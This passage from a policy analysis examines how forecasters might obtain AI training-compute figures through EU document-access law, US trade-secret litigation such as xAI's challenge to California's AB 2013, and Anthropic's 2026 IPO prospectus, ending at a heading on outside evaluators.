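A 2025 EU ruling limits a company's power to decide for itself what is secret. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a customer wanted to know how an automated credit check had led a phone company to refuse her a contract. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that when a company claims a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh that claim against the customer's right to an explanation. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) applies this idea to training summaries and warns that the Commission's template may lead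 companies to disclose too little. A forecaster can't use the ruling directly, because it concerns people's rights over decisions about themselves.

### Asking the Commission for one number

Forecasters can instead use Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. It lets any EU citizen, resident or registered organization ask for documents the Commission holds. If a researcher in Berlin asks for the compute figure in the January notification, the Commission has 15 working days to reply, which it can extend by another 15 in exceptional cases. It would normally consult the developer first, but the developer can't veto the release.

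The researcher is better off asking for the notification than for the Annex XI file, which the Commission may never have requested. The law covers only existing documents, as the US Freedom of Information Act does, so the Commission would not have to calculate a growth rate from several files.

The Commission would probably refuse under Article 4(2) of the regulation, which protects commercial interests "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". It could also cite the exception for inspections, investigations and audits while it is still reviewing the company's answers to the August requests. It must normally explain how releasing a document would specifically harm the protected interest, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable.

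For some kinds of file, however, EU courts let the Commission presume harm without examining each document. The Court of Justice accepted this for state-aid investigations in *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), partly because the rules on state aid gave outsiders no right to see the file. The Commission could argue that Article 78 has the same effect for AI files. The researcher could cite *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), which concerned a drug-trial report that a company had submitted to get its medicine approved. The Court refused to require a presumption of harm for the report. The company had to show which passages would harm it and how, and it lost the case.

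An Annex XI file resembles both. Like the drug report, it contains test results that a company prepares for a regulator, but the Commission may also obtain it while investigating the company. The researcher would have a better chance with a notification made before any investigation.

For a new model, the company could probably show harm even without a presumption, for example by explaining that rivals could use the figure to estimate how efficient its methods are. Harm becomes harder to show as the model ages. In *Baumeister* (2018), a case about the files of Germany's financial regulator, the Court of Justice held that business information generally stops being secret after five years, unless the company shows that it is still essential to its commercial position. If courts applied this to AI files, researchers could obtain 2026 figures in 2031. By then, if compute kept growing 5x a year,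 the largest training runs would be about 3,000 times larger. Researchers could use the old figures to check past estimates but would learn little from them about current models.

In the US, a company can probably keep a voluntarily reported figure secret for as long as it treats the figure as private. The EU test depends more on whether releasing the figure would still do harm, which favors researchers who want old data.

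To win on overriding public interest, the researcher would need a more specific argument than the general value of transparency. They could argue that governments are deciding on power stations and safety rules that take years to put in place, and that the public can't judge those decisions without knowing how fast compute is growing. The Commission could reply that it can consider the figures itself without publishing them. That would keep officials informed but wouldn't allow independent checks on their forecasts.

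Partial access helps less here than it would with a long report. Under Article 4(6), the Commission must release the parts of a document that no exception covers. If it blacked out the compute figure, the researcher might receive the model's name and a date. A date months before release would still show roughly how long the company took to develop the model, although the Commission might withhold that too.

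The researcher could also ask for the model's energy use. A separate EU regulation, 1367/2006, presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information that relates to emissions into the environment, except in investigations. The Commission could argue that this presumption doesn't apply, because electricity use is not itself an emission. The company would also have good reason to resist, because an outsider who knew the chip type and the energy use could estimate the training compute. For example, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 520 gigawatt-hours on H100 chips that run at 40% utilization and each need about 1,500 watts, including cooling and other equipment.

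The Commission has explored energy labels for AI models but lacks a legal basis for them in the AI Act, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*. The EU's existing energy statistics cover data centers, not individual models.

Enforcement began recently, and neither the EU courts nor the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, appears to have decided a case about access to a developer's AI Act files. If the Commission refuses a request twice, a researcher can complain to the Ombudsman, who can recommend release but not order it, or go to the EU's General Court. A court case can easily take more than a year, and by then the figure would be out of date for a forecaster who wanted a current one.

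### Forecasts from the companies themselves

The AI Office may soon receive forecasts as well as data. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that, at a meeting of the Code's signatories, the Commission discussed having each company estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants considered combining these estimates into an industry-wide view. It is unclear whether the public would see the result.

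A combined forecast could help outsiders more than old compute figures, because companies can base their estimates on planned training runs and tests of unreleased models. If five companies expected to reach a given level in 4, 6, 9, 12 and 20 months, the Commission could publish the median of nine months without naming the companies. All five would have to forecast the same level, but companies currently define their own levels.

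Companies might also skew their estimates, giving late dates to avoid new rules or early ones to impress investors. The Commission could check for this by comparing past forecasts with when companies actually reached each level. If it published the average error, forecasters could adjust the next estimate, for example by moving it three months earlier if companies had typically reached a level three months before they predicted.

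## Trade-secret lawsuits against disclosure laws

A legislature could order developers to publish training-compute figures instead of collecting them in confidence. In the United States, courts treat trade secrets as property, so a developer could then sue under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The developer xAI is using this argument against a California law on training data.

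### Monsanto's pesticide data

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data on its effects on health and the environment. In 1978 Congress changed the pesticide law so that the EPA could disclose much of this data to the public and use it to judge competitors' applications. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data, sued.

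In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. Disclosure would take Monsanto's property if it defeated the company's "reasonable investment-backed expectation", meaning what it could fairly count on when it gave the EPA the data. Congress had changed the rules twice, so the outcome depended on when Monsanto submitted the data.

| Date of submission | Rule at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? | Closest AI equivalent |
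|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No | Data a developer volunteers without agreed terms |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not disclose data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes | Answers to the Commerce Department's 2024 survey |
| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could disclose health and safety data | No | Figures filed under a future law that provides for publication |

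Between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto gave the EPA its data because the law guaranteed that they would be kept secret. Breaking that guarantee would have destroyed the data's value, which came from competitors not having them. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the EPA might disclose its data, so the company could decide whether a registration was worth the risk.

The Court left the law in force, although Hattingh (2025) writes in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that it struck down part of it. The Court reasoned that disclosure served a public purpose and that Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation. Congress could therefore probably publish the 2024 survey answers if it repealed the confidentiality clause and paid the companies for any loss. The loss might be small for a model that OpenAI retired two years ago, although a court would have to determine the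 amount.

### Cigarette ingredients in Massachusetts

A company may have a reasonable expectation of secrecy even if nobody promised it. In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The largest companies had already released a combined list of 599 ingredients in 1994, so the dispute was over which ingredients each brand contained.

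In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit ruled against Massachusetts. As Hattingh explains, the court inferred the tobacco companies' expectation of secrecy from a long legal tradition of letting them keep their ingredients secret. It also wanted better evidence that publishing the ingredients would help. According to the lead opinion, a state that destroys a valuable trade secret should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

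The First Circuit's ruling is more useful to AI developers than *Monsanto*, which relied on a government promise of confidentiality. A developer that has never given its compute figures to anyone can't cite such a promise. But cigarette makers could cite decades of protection for their recipes, while AI companies have kept the compute behind their best models secret only since about 2023. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

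### AB 2013 and xAI's objections

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train any generative AI system they have offered to Californians since January 1, 2022. The law lists 12 topics, including the sources and size of the datasets, how the developer cleaned them, when it used them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. It exempts systems used only for security, aircraft or national defense, but has no exception for trade secrets.

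Forecasters would learn little about training compute from these summaries, because developers may give the number of data points in general ranges. The summaries could still help them interpret test scores. Hattingh (2026) notes in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that outsiders can use information about training data to judge whether a model had already seen the test questions.

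xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked a federal judge to block the law while the case continued. It made three constitutional claims.

xAI first argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets. It compares forced publication to seizing land, which requires compensation however good the government's reasons are. As a fallback, it argues that the law is also a taking under the more usual test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the economic damage, the character of the government's action and the owner's expectations. xAI began developing models in early 2023, and legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, so the company says it could not have expected the law.

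xAI also claims that the law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to publish statements it would rather not make. It asks for strict scrutiny, a test under which the state must show a compelling reason for the law and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. Few laws pass.

xAI's other objection is that AB 2013 is too vague to follow. The law doesn't define "dataset", and xAI says it can't tell whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the attorney general has not issued guidance. The law has no enforcement clause, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

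California replied that xAI should have expected more regulation even though generative AI was new. It defends the law as a way to give consumers accurate information about products they may buy. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the state asked on appeal for rational-basis review, which requires only a legitimate reason for the law.

Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal any trade secrets. If xAI has invented an unusually good way to filter data, it can say that it filters its data without describing the method. He knows of no case in which a company won by comparing the loss of a trade secret to the seizure of land. He thinks the state's position is weaker for models released before the law passed, because xAI can no longer choose to keep those models out of California.

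### The rulings so far

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 on March 4, 2026, but he let the case continue. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he did so because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against xAI. He found the takings claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about how companies develop AI models.

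The ruling was more about xAI's evidence than about training data in general. The judge wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires likely success. xAI could return to court with a specific list of datasets and an estimate of each one's value to a rival. Courts can seal such evidence, so xAI would not have to make its secrets public to prove its case.

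On the speech claim, Judge Bernal followed an August 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about an Oregon law that makes drug companies report and explain certain drug prices. By two votes to one, the appeals court treated the reports as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial public interest and a reasonable way to serve it. It also found that companies in a heavily regulated industry could not reasonably expect all their trade secrets to stay secret.

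xAI attacked that decision in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed when the drug companies asked the Supreme Court to hear their case. It pointed out that the pesticide industry had also been heavily regulated, yet Monsanto won protection for some of its data. That is true only of the data Monsanto submitted under an explicit promise. For its data from before 1972, the Court cited heavy regulation as a reason why Monsanto should have expected that the government might disclose them.

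In June the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether to take the drug case (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). A decision for the drug companies could remove the precedent that the AB 2013 ruling relied on.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief supporting California. A separate brief, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argued that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their AI systems and that transparency laws can break this monopoly.

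Three appeals judges heard the case on November 18. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they appeared skeptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, so AB 2013 remains in force. If xAI loses the appeal, it can still try to prove its claims at trial.

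The speech claim could have much wider effects than the takings claim. Transformer notes that if the judges applied strict scrutiny to AB 2013, companies could use the ruling against SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Those laws are hard to attack as takings because they let developers redact trade secrets, but redaction doesn't address a company's objection, on speech grounds, to publishing a risk assessment at all.

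### What rivals could learn from a few numbers

Developers' first argument for secrecy is that technical disclosures are more useful to competitors than to consumers. Someone who wants help with a tax form cares whether the model gets it right, and can test that directly. A rival's engineers can infer a developer's decisions from a technical summary. xAI says that if it named its data sources, competitors would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. A list could be valuable even if every source on it were public, because finding a good combination takes expensive experiments.

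Totals can reveal strategy too. Suppose one law requires a developer to publish its training compute and another requires the amount of training data. If the figures are 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 40 trillion tokens, a rival can use Epoch AI's formula, C = 6 × N × D, to calculate that the model uses about 2.1 trillion parameters per token. Each disclosure might look harmless to the legislature that required it, but together they reveal the model's size, which neither law required the developer to publish.

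A company's compute use can also reveal that a better method exists. If a competitor learns that the company used a fifth as much compute to build an equally capable model, the competitor knows that a large saving is possible and can assign people to look for it. The company may have spent a year finding out whether that search was worth the money, and the competitor no longer has to.

Developers also worry that disclosure will discourage future investment. If rivals can copy a discovery as soon as it works, a company has less reason to pay for the failed experiments that led to it. A developer can later publish a figure that a judge wrongly kept secret, but an appeal can't restore secrecy once competitors have read the figure. This is why xAI wanted an injunction before trial instead of compensation afterward. xAI also says that AB 2013 provides no way to claim compensation.

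These arguments are stronger for a precise figure about a new model than for the summaries AB 2013 requires. Hattingh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their summaries. xAI also posted a limited disclosure as a precaution, and says the disclosure contains no trade secrets. It mainly fears that California will later demand more detail.

A compromise would be to publish precise figures a year after each model's release. Competitors would have had a year to study the model by then, and forecasters could still use the figures to correct their trend estimates.

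### Training compute, test scores and growth rates

Suppose California passed a law in 2027 requiring large developers to publish the training compute of every new model, the test scores of their best unreleased model, and the yearly growth of their largest training run. A court would ask whether each figure is secret and whether it is valuable because it is secret. It would also ask what the developer could expect when it produced the figure or gave it to the state.

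OpenAI and Anthropic could easily show that they keep their training compute secret. Whether that secrecy is valuable depends on how well rivals can already estimate the figures. A developer would have to show that rivals can't estimate them accurately, and it would need evidence about its own models because general claims about the industry did not persuade Judge Bernal.

The last question favors the state if the law covers only training runs that begin after it passes. Developers would then know the rule before they spent the money, much as Monsanto did after 1978. But forecasters would have to wait for two models from the same company before they could calculate a growth rate. If the first run began in early 2028 and the next a year later, they might not have that rate until late 2029. California could ask for older figures too, but developers would then have a better claim that they had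 relied on secrecy.

Even for new models, the comparison with Monsanto is imperfect, because Monsanto received a government registration in return for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins, an ordinary product, as a special benefit of that kind. Developers could argue that selling access to an AI model is ordinary commerce too. Hattingh suggests that a state could offer something in return for disclosure, such as protection from certain lawsuits.

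A test score for an unreleased model would be the hardest figure to obtain. Hattingh points out that the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could itself be a trade secret. A rival that learned of a sudden jump in a competitor's coding score might change its plans that week. If the developer had given the model to government testers under a confidentiality agreement, it could also cite that agreement as a promise of confidentiality.

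California's defense against a free-speech claim would also be weaker, because the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about drug prices concerned products that people could buy, and nobody outside the company can buy an internal model. The state would need a different justification, such as protecting the public from dangerous uses inside the company. No court appears to have decided whether improving forecasts of AI progress would justify requiring disclosure.

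A legislature could avoid much of this legal risk by requiring disclosure only once a model is released, when anyone can test it and rivals would learn little from an old score. Forecasters could still use the date of the score. If a developer revealed in November, on releasing a model, that the model had reached 70% on a public test in March, forecasters would learn that the company's internal models had been eight months ahead of its products on that test. Several such dates would show whether the delay was growing.

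A growth rate alone doesn't reveal how much compute a developer used. That makes a trade-secret claim harder because, as Hattingh observes, general facts reveal less than specific ones. But if one of the underlying figures is public, the growth rate can reveal the other. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If Meta reported that the compute for its largest run had since grown 5x a year for two years, anyone could calculate that the newer model took about 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An industry-wide average might avoid a taking altogether if nobody could work out any one company's figure from it.

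A law that required developers to publish the number of operations used in training would be much less vague than AB 2013, provided it specified which kinds of training to count. It would also be easier to challenge as a taking, because a developer ordered to publish an exact figure could tell the court precisely what it would lose. xAI can't easily show that AB 2013's "high-level summary" destroys its secrets, because the law lets it decide, at least at first, how much detail to give.

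### Could today's exemptions block tomorrow's laws?

Hattingh's 2025 article examines the exemptions that legislators write to avoid such lawsuits. The bills he studied in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois let developers redact trade secrets from their published safety documents. SB 53, which Newsom signed two weeks later, kept such an exemption. Hattingh accepts that developers need some protection, but he warns that an unconditional exemption leads them to expect that the law will always put their trade secrets ahead of public safety. If a state later requires more disclosure, a developer could cite the exemption as proof that it had a reasonable expectation of secrecy.

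*Monsanto* suggests this danger is more limited than it sounds. Congress promised secrecy in 1972 and withdrew the promise in 1978, and the Court protected only the data companies had submitted in between. California could likewise end an exemption for future models. A cigarette recipe may stay the same for decades, but AI companies produce new compute figures with every model, so an old expectation of secrecy would soon stop covering the figures forecasters most want.

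*Philip Morris* strengthens Hattingh's warning because the court relied on legal tradition rather than a promise with a clear end date. After ten years of unconditional exemptions, a developer could say that it had built its business around secrecy. It might have chosen an easily copied training method because it expected the method to stay secret. A change in the law would then harm investments the developer had already made.

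One of Hattingh's two proposed remedies is a public-interest exception to the trade-secret exemption. Developers could not redact a trade secret if the public needed it to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. They could still redact it for other reasons, such as national security. Oregon's drug-price law has a similar rule. According to PYMNTS, the state may publish trade secrets only when it finds that doing so is in the public interest. The Ninth Circuit upheld that law.

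The other remedy is a procedure for contesting redactions. A developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge the redactions. The developer could then defend them or suggest another way to inform the public, and would publish a new version after the decision. This would deter companies from calling something a trade secret merely because it is embarrassing. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow such challenges, and members of the public can petition for one.

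The contest procedure would help forecasters get a figure such as training compute only if a law already required developers to include it in a document. The exception has a similar limit. A forecaster could argue that people can't understand the risks of AI without knowing how fast capabilities are growing, but a developer would reply that describing the current model's dangers is enough. The legislature would have to name the figures in the law to settle the matter.

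Hattingh considers the exception more important, because it would warn developers now that some of their secrets may become public. Legislators who want to keep an exemption could give part of the same warning more easily, by stating in the law that it doesn't promise secrecy for models trained after a certain date.

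## Anthropic's stock-market filing

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic gave its confidential accounts to a US regulator, and they became public less than five months later. Anthropic wanted to sell shares to the public, and US securities law requires companies that do so to publish their accounts. The required financial disclosure is far more detailed than the training-data summary that xAI went to court over.

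### From confidential draft to public prospectus

The regulator was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets. A company that wants to sell shares for the first time usually files Form S-1, which is mostly a prospectus describing the company's business, finances and risks to investors. The SEC lets companies submit drafts confidentially, so they can correct the drafts or abandon the sale before competitors see their figures. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft but disclosed none of the figures in it.

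A company can withdraw its draft at any time, and Fortune (2026) warned in June that the public sometimes never hears about it. If the company goes ahead, it must publicly file the S-1 and every earlier draft. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, it must do so at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings where it presents the offering to investors.

Some of Anthropic's figures leaked before then. In late September, Reuters saw a copy of the confidential prospectus. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion.

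Anthropic published the prospectus on October 26, with accounts up to June 30. Some readers accused it of hiding weaker third-quarter results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that the company could not have prepared full third-quarter accounts to the required standard in the 26 days after the quarter ended, and predicted that the next amendment would contain them. The November 2 amendment included the accounts.

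Anthropic had little choice but to update its filing, because the accounts in a prospectus can be at most 134 days old when the SEC clears the sale. A trader quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* calculated that the June accounts would expire on November 11, one day after the roadshow could begin. Anthropic set a price range on November 10, and its shares began trading on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

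### Why securities law ends in publication

The SEC checks whether a prospectus leaves out anything important, but it doesn't decide whether the shares are worth buying. Investors decide that, so a prospectus has to be public to be useful. Safety laws, by contrast, mostly work through officials, who can read a report and respond to it without telling the public.

Publishing a prospectus also lets a company sell shares to the public. Anthropic's sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). California's SB 53 offers developers no comparable reward for reporting an incident. A company that finds the SEC's terms too demanding can stay private, as Anthropic did for its first five years.

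Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus, and outside auditors check the annual accounts, so these figures are more reliable than those a company chooses to put in a blog post. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, it must also publish regular financial reports, which should give forecasters a continuing series. The SEC also publishes its letters to a company about its drafts, along with the replies, at least 20 business days after clearing the sale. If SEC staff asked Anthropic how it divides its compute between research and customers, forecasters may be able to read the answer.

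A safety law could copy part of this arrangement by keeping a report confidential until the developer sells access to the model, then publishing it. This would work better for totals and test scores than for detailed accounts of incidents, which could still help attackers at that point.

### Compute spending in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 3.8 times the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier. The filing only partly breaks down this spending by purpose. It reports the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, but Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it allocates them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated the rest of the breakdown.

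| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8x | Anthropic's filing |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3x | Anthropic's filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4x | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9x | Tom's Hardware's estimate |

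The last row is the total minus the two rows above it, so it depends on the estimate for free access. Even if free access cost nothing in one year and the maximum in the other, spending on training, research and internal use still grew between 4.5x and 5.5x. A forecaster who had only the total would therefore have underestimated how fast Anthropic was expanding its research. The figure for paying customers is not exact either, because a company's cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute.

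Internal use may account for some of the growth, but the filing doesn't separate it from training. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. That figure shows how common internal use has become, but it can't rise much higher, so it will be a poor measure of further automation.

### Epoch AI's growth rate

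The November amendment put compute and infrastructure spending for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.81 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Subtracting first-half spending leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than Anthropic spent in the previous six months.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about 4x a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's has grown 3x a year. Anthropic's spending in that quarter is equivalent to about $39.5 billion a year, or 91 times the 2023 figure. The midpoints of the two periods are about 3.1 years apart, so annual growth was 91^(1/3.1), or about 4.3x.

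Spending growth looks quite different over shorter periods. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was 4.8 times its level a year earlier. It was also 76% higher than in the second quarter, when the company spent $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). At that quarterly rate, spending would grow nearly tenfold in a year.

Part of that jump came from higher prices. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5 billion of capacity bought through short-term deals. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) describes these deals as costing significantly more than multiyear ones. If the capacity cost twice as much per chip, the same chips would have cost $2.5 billion at multiyear prices, and third-quarter spending would have grown 3.6x over the year instead of 4.8x. A single expensive quarter has less effect on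 Epoch's longer series.

Forecasters can also use the filing to estimate Anthropic's future compute spending. In the 12 months after September 30, Anthropic had to pay $69.8 billion under its existing commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It had spent about $21.8 billion on compute in the previous 12 months, so the commitments suggest growth of roughly 3.2x. This comparison is inexact because a company may spread the cost of equipment over several years in its accounts. But Anthropic can also buy more short-term capacity, as it did in the third quarter, so growth close to Epoch's trend looks plausible for another year. The commitments are a weaker guide to later years because Anthropic has time to sign new deals.

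### How far off were the outside estimates?

In September 2026, before the leak to Reuters, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) used figures for Anthropic's compute spending of $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025, with a margin of error of about 20%. Both figures were close, but an earlier Epoch AI breakdown, which Epoch called "somewhat speculative", was less accurate on Anthropic's total expenses.

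| Figure | Outside figure | Anthropic's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending, 2024 | $2.5 billion | About $2.4 billion | Within about 10% |
| Compute spending, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% too low |
| Total expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 23% too low |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion | 1% too low |
| Total commitments, November 2026 | $630–807 billion | $895.4 billion | 10–30% too low |

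Epoch took its compute figures from reporting by The Information, so the comparison mainly tests how accurate the leaks were. An outsider working only from chip sales and satellite images might have been much further off. The estimate of total expenses also relied on a leak, but the leaked figure was a projected loss that excluded depreciation and some other costs. These omissions may explain much of the error.

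The breakdown also put the cost of serving customers at $2.7 billion in 2025, or 40% of compute spending. A forecaster who applied that share to the first half of 2026 would have estimated about $3.6 billion, but Anthropic reported $2.38 billion. The 40% estimate was reasonable for 2025, but the company's use of compute was changing quickly, and nobody outside could see the change until the filing.

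Epoch had more trouble reconciling Anthropic's physical capacity with its spending. A leaked OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. Anthropic had reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on compute that year. Replacing the $6.8 billion estimate of Anthropic's spending with the company's own figure of $7.33 billion raises this to only 45%.

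Epoch suggested that much of Anthropic's capacity might have arrived late in 2025, and the accounts give this some support. Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion in the last quarter, two and a half times its quarterly average for the first half of the year. OpenAI's spending probably rose during the year too, so cheaper chips may explain part of the difference. The filing contains no figures in gigawatts that could settle the question.

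### Was the total for commitments redacted?

The October prospectus described Anthropic's largest compute deals but did not give a total for its commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) called the total "redacted". Tom's Hardware described it as blank, like several other figures in the document. Early versions of a prospectus often have blanks for figures that are not final, and Tom's Hardware noted that companies normally fill them in before they set a price. The November amendment gave the total as $895.4 billion, so Anthropic had left it blank rather than redacted it.

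Meanwhile, outsiders tried to calculate the total from the same document. Tully added up seven contracts and got $630 billion, Tom's Hardware got $782–807 billion, and MarketWatch got as much as $807 billion. The totals differed partly because some contracts set a minimum payment and others a maximum. All three were too low, and the prospectus mentioned other deals that it did not describe.

The draft that Reuters saw listed deals totaling at least $518 billion, including up to $84.5 billion for xAI and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. By the October prospectus, the xAI deal had grown to as much as $120.5 billion and the Microsoft deal to at least $44.9 billion. Anthropic must also publish its earlier drafts, so researchers can compare them to see roughly when it expanded its plans.

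Companies must attach important contracts to the S-1, but they may redact terms that are not material to investors and that they treat as private. They must mark each redaction. They don't need the SEC's permission first, although its staff can ask to see the full contract and the company's reasons. The privacy condition resembles the test the Supreme Court adopted for freedom-of-information requests in *Argus Leader*, but securities law adds the condition about investors.

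Because of that condition, Anthropic could not use the rule on contracts to leave the total of a large commitment out of its prospectus if investors needed to know it. But it might be able to redact the price per chip-hour in a contract with Amazon, if investors could judge the deal without it. Forecasters need that price to convert spending into computing power.

### Dollars, chips and training runs

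Epoch had to guess the hourly price per chip when it estimated Anthropic's chip count at the end of 2024. It divided a spending rate of about $3.58 billion a year by $1.95 an hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives the equivalent of 209,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its 90% range was 145,000 to 298,000 because both the price and the year-end spending rate were uncertain.

Anthropic's exact accounts remove only some of this uncertainty. At Epoch's 2024 price range of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour, Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for 1.8 to 3.0 million H100-equivalents. Prices have probably changed since 2024, and Anthropic rents several kinds of chip from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD without disclosing how much it spends on each.

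The filing is even less informative about individual models, because it does not describe any training run. Suppose Anthropic carried out one large run in the first half of 2026, paid $1.95 per H100-hour and achieved 40% utilization. If the run cost a tenth of the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, it would have used about 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If it cost the full amount, it would have used about 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Outsiders already had nearly the same range for Mythos, so the filing does very little to narrow it.

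A forecaster also can't assume that other developers are growing as fast as Anthropic. The computing power of AI chips sold has grown only about 2.5x a year. Spending and computing power are not the same, but Anthropic's 4x growth in spending probably reflects a growing share of the world's chips as well as industry growth.

### What SpaceX and OpenAI have disclosed

SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, went public in June 2026. Its filing revealed that Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month for compute. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* noted this while Anthropic's own draft filing was still confidential. Anthropic later disclosed that the payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once xAI had delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December.

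A researcher who saw xAI's data centers in satellite images and assumed that xAI used every chip inside them would have overestimated xAI's training capacity and underestimated Anthropic's. Researchers could correct part of that error using SpaceX's filing, months before Anthropic published anything. Even if a company keeps a compute deal secret, the deal may become public when the other party sells shares.

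OpenAI has also submitted a confidential draft to the SEC, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company will not go public in 2026. Its 2025 accounts became public through a leak to the writer Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified. They showed costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Forecasters who compare the two companies therefore have published accounts for Anthropic and mostly leaks for OpenAI. OpenAI will have to publish its drafts if it goes public, but if it withdraws, the public may never see the accounts it gave the SEC.

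## Evaluators who see confidential data and publish findings

Anthropic's accounts show how much the company spends on compute, but not what its unreleased models can do. A few outside organizations learn some of this by testing models before release or working inside AI developers, and they publish part of what they find. This gives forecasters results they could not have produced themselves and usually can't check.

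### Two years of British tests, without names

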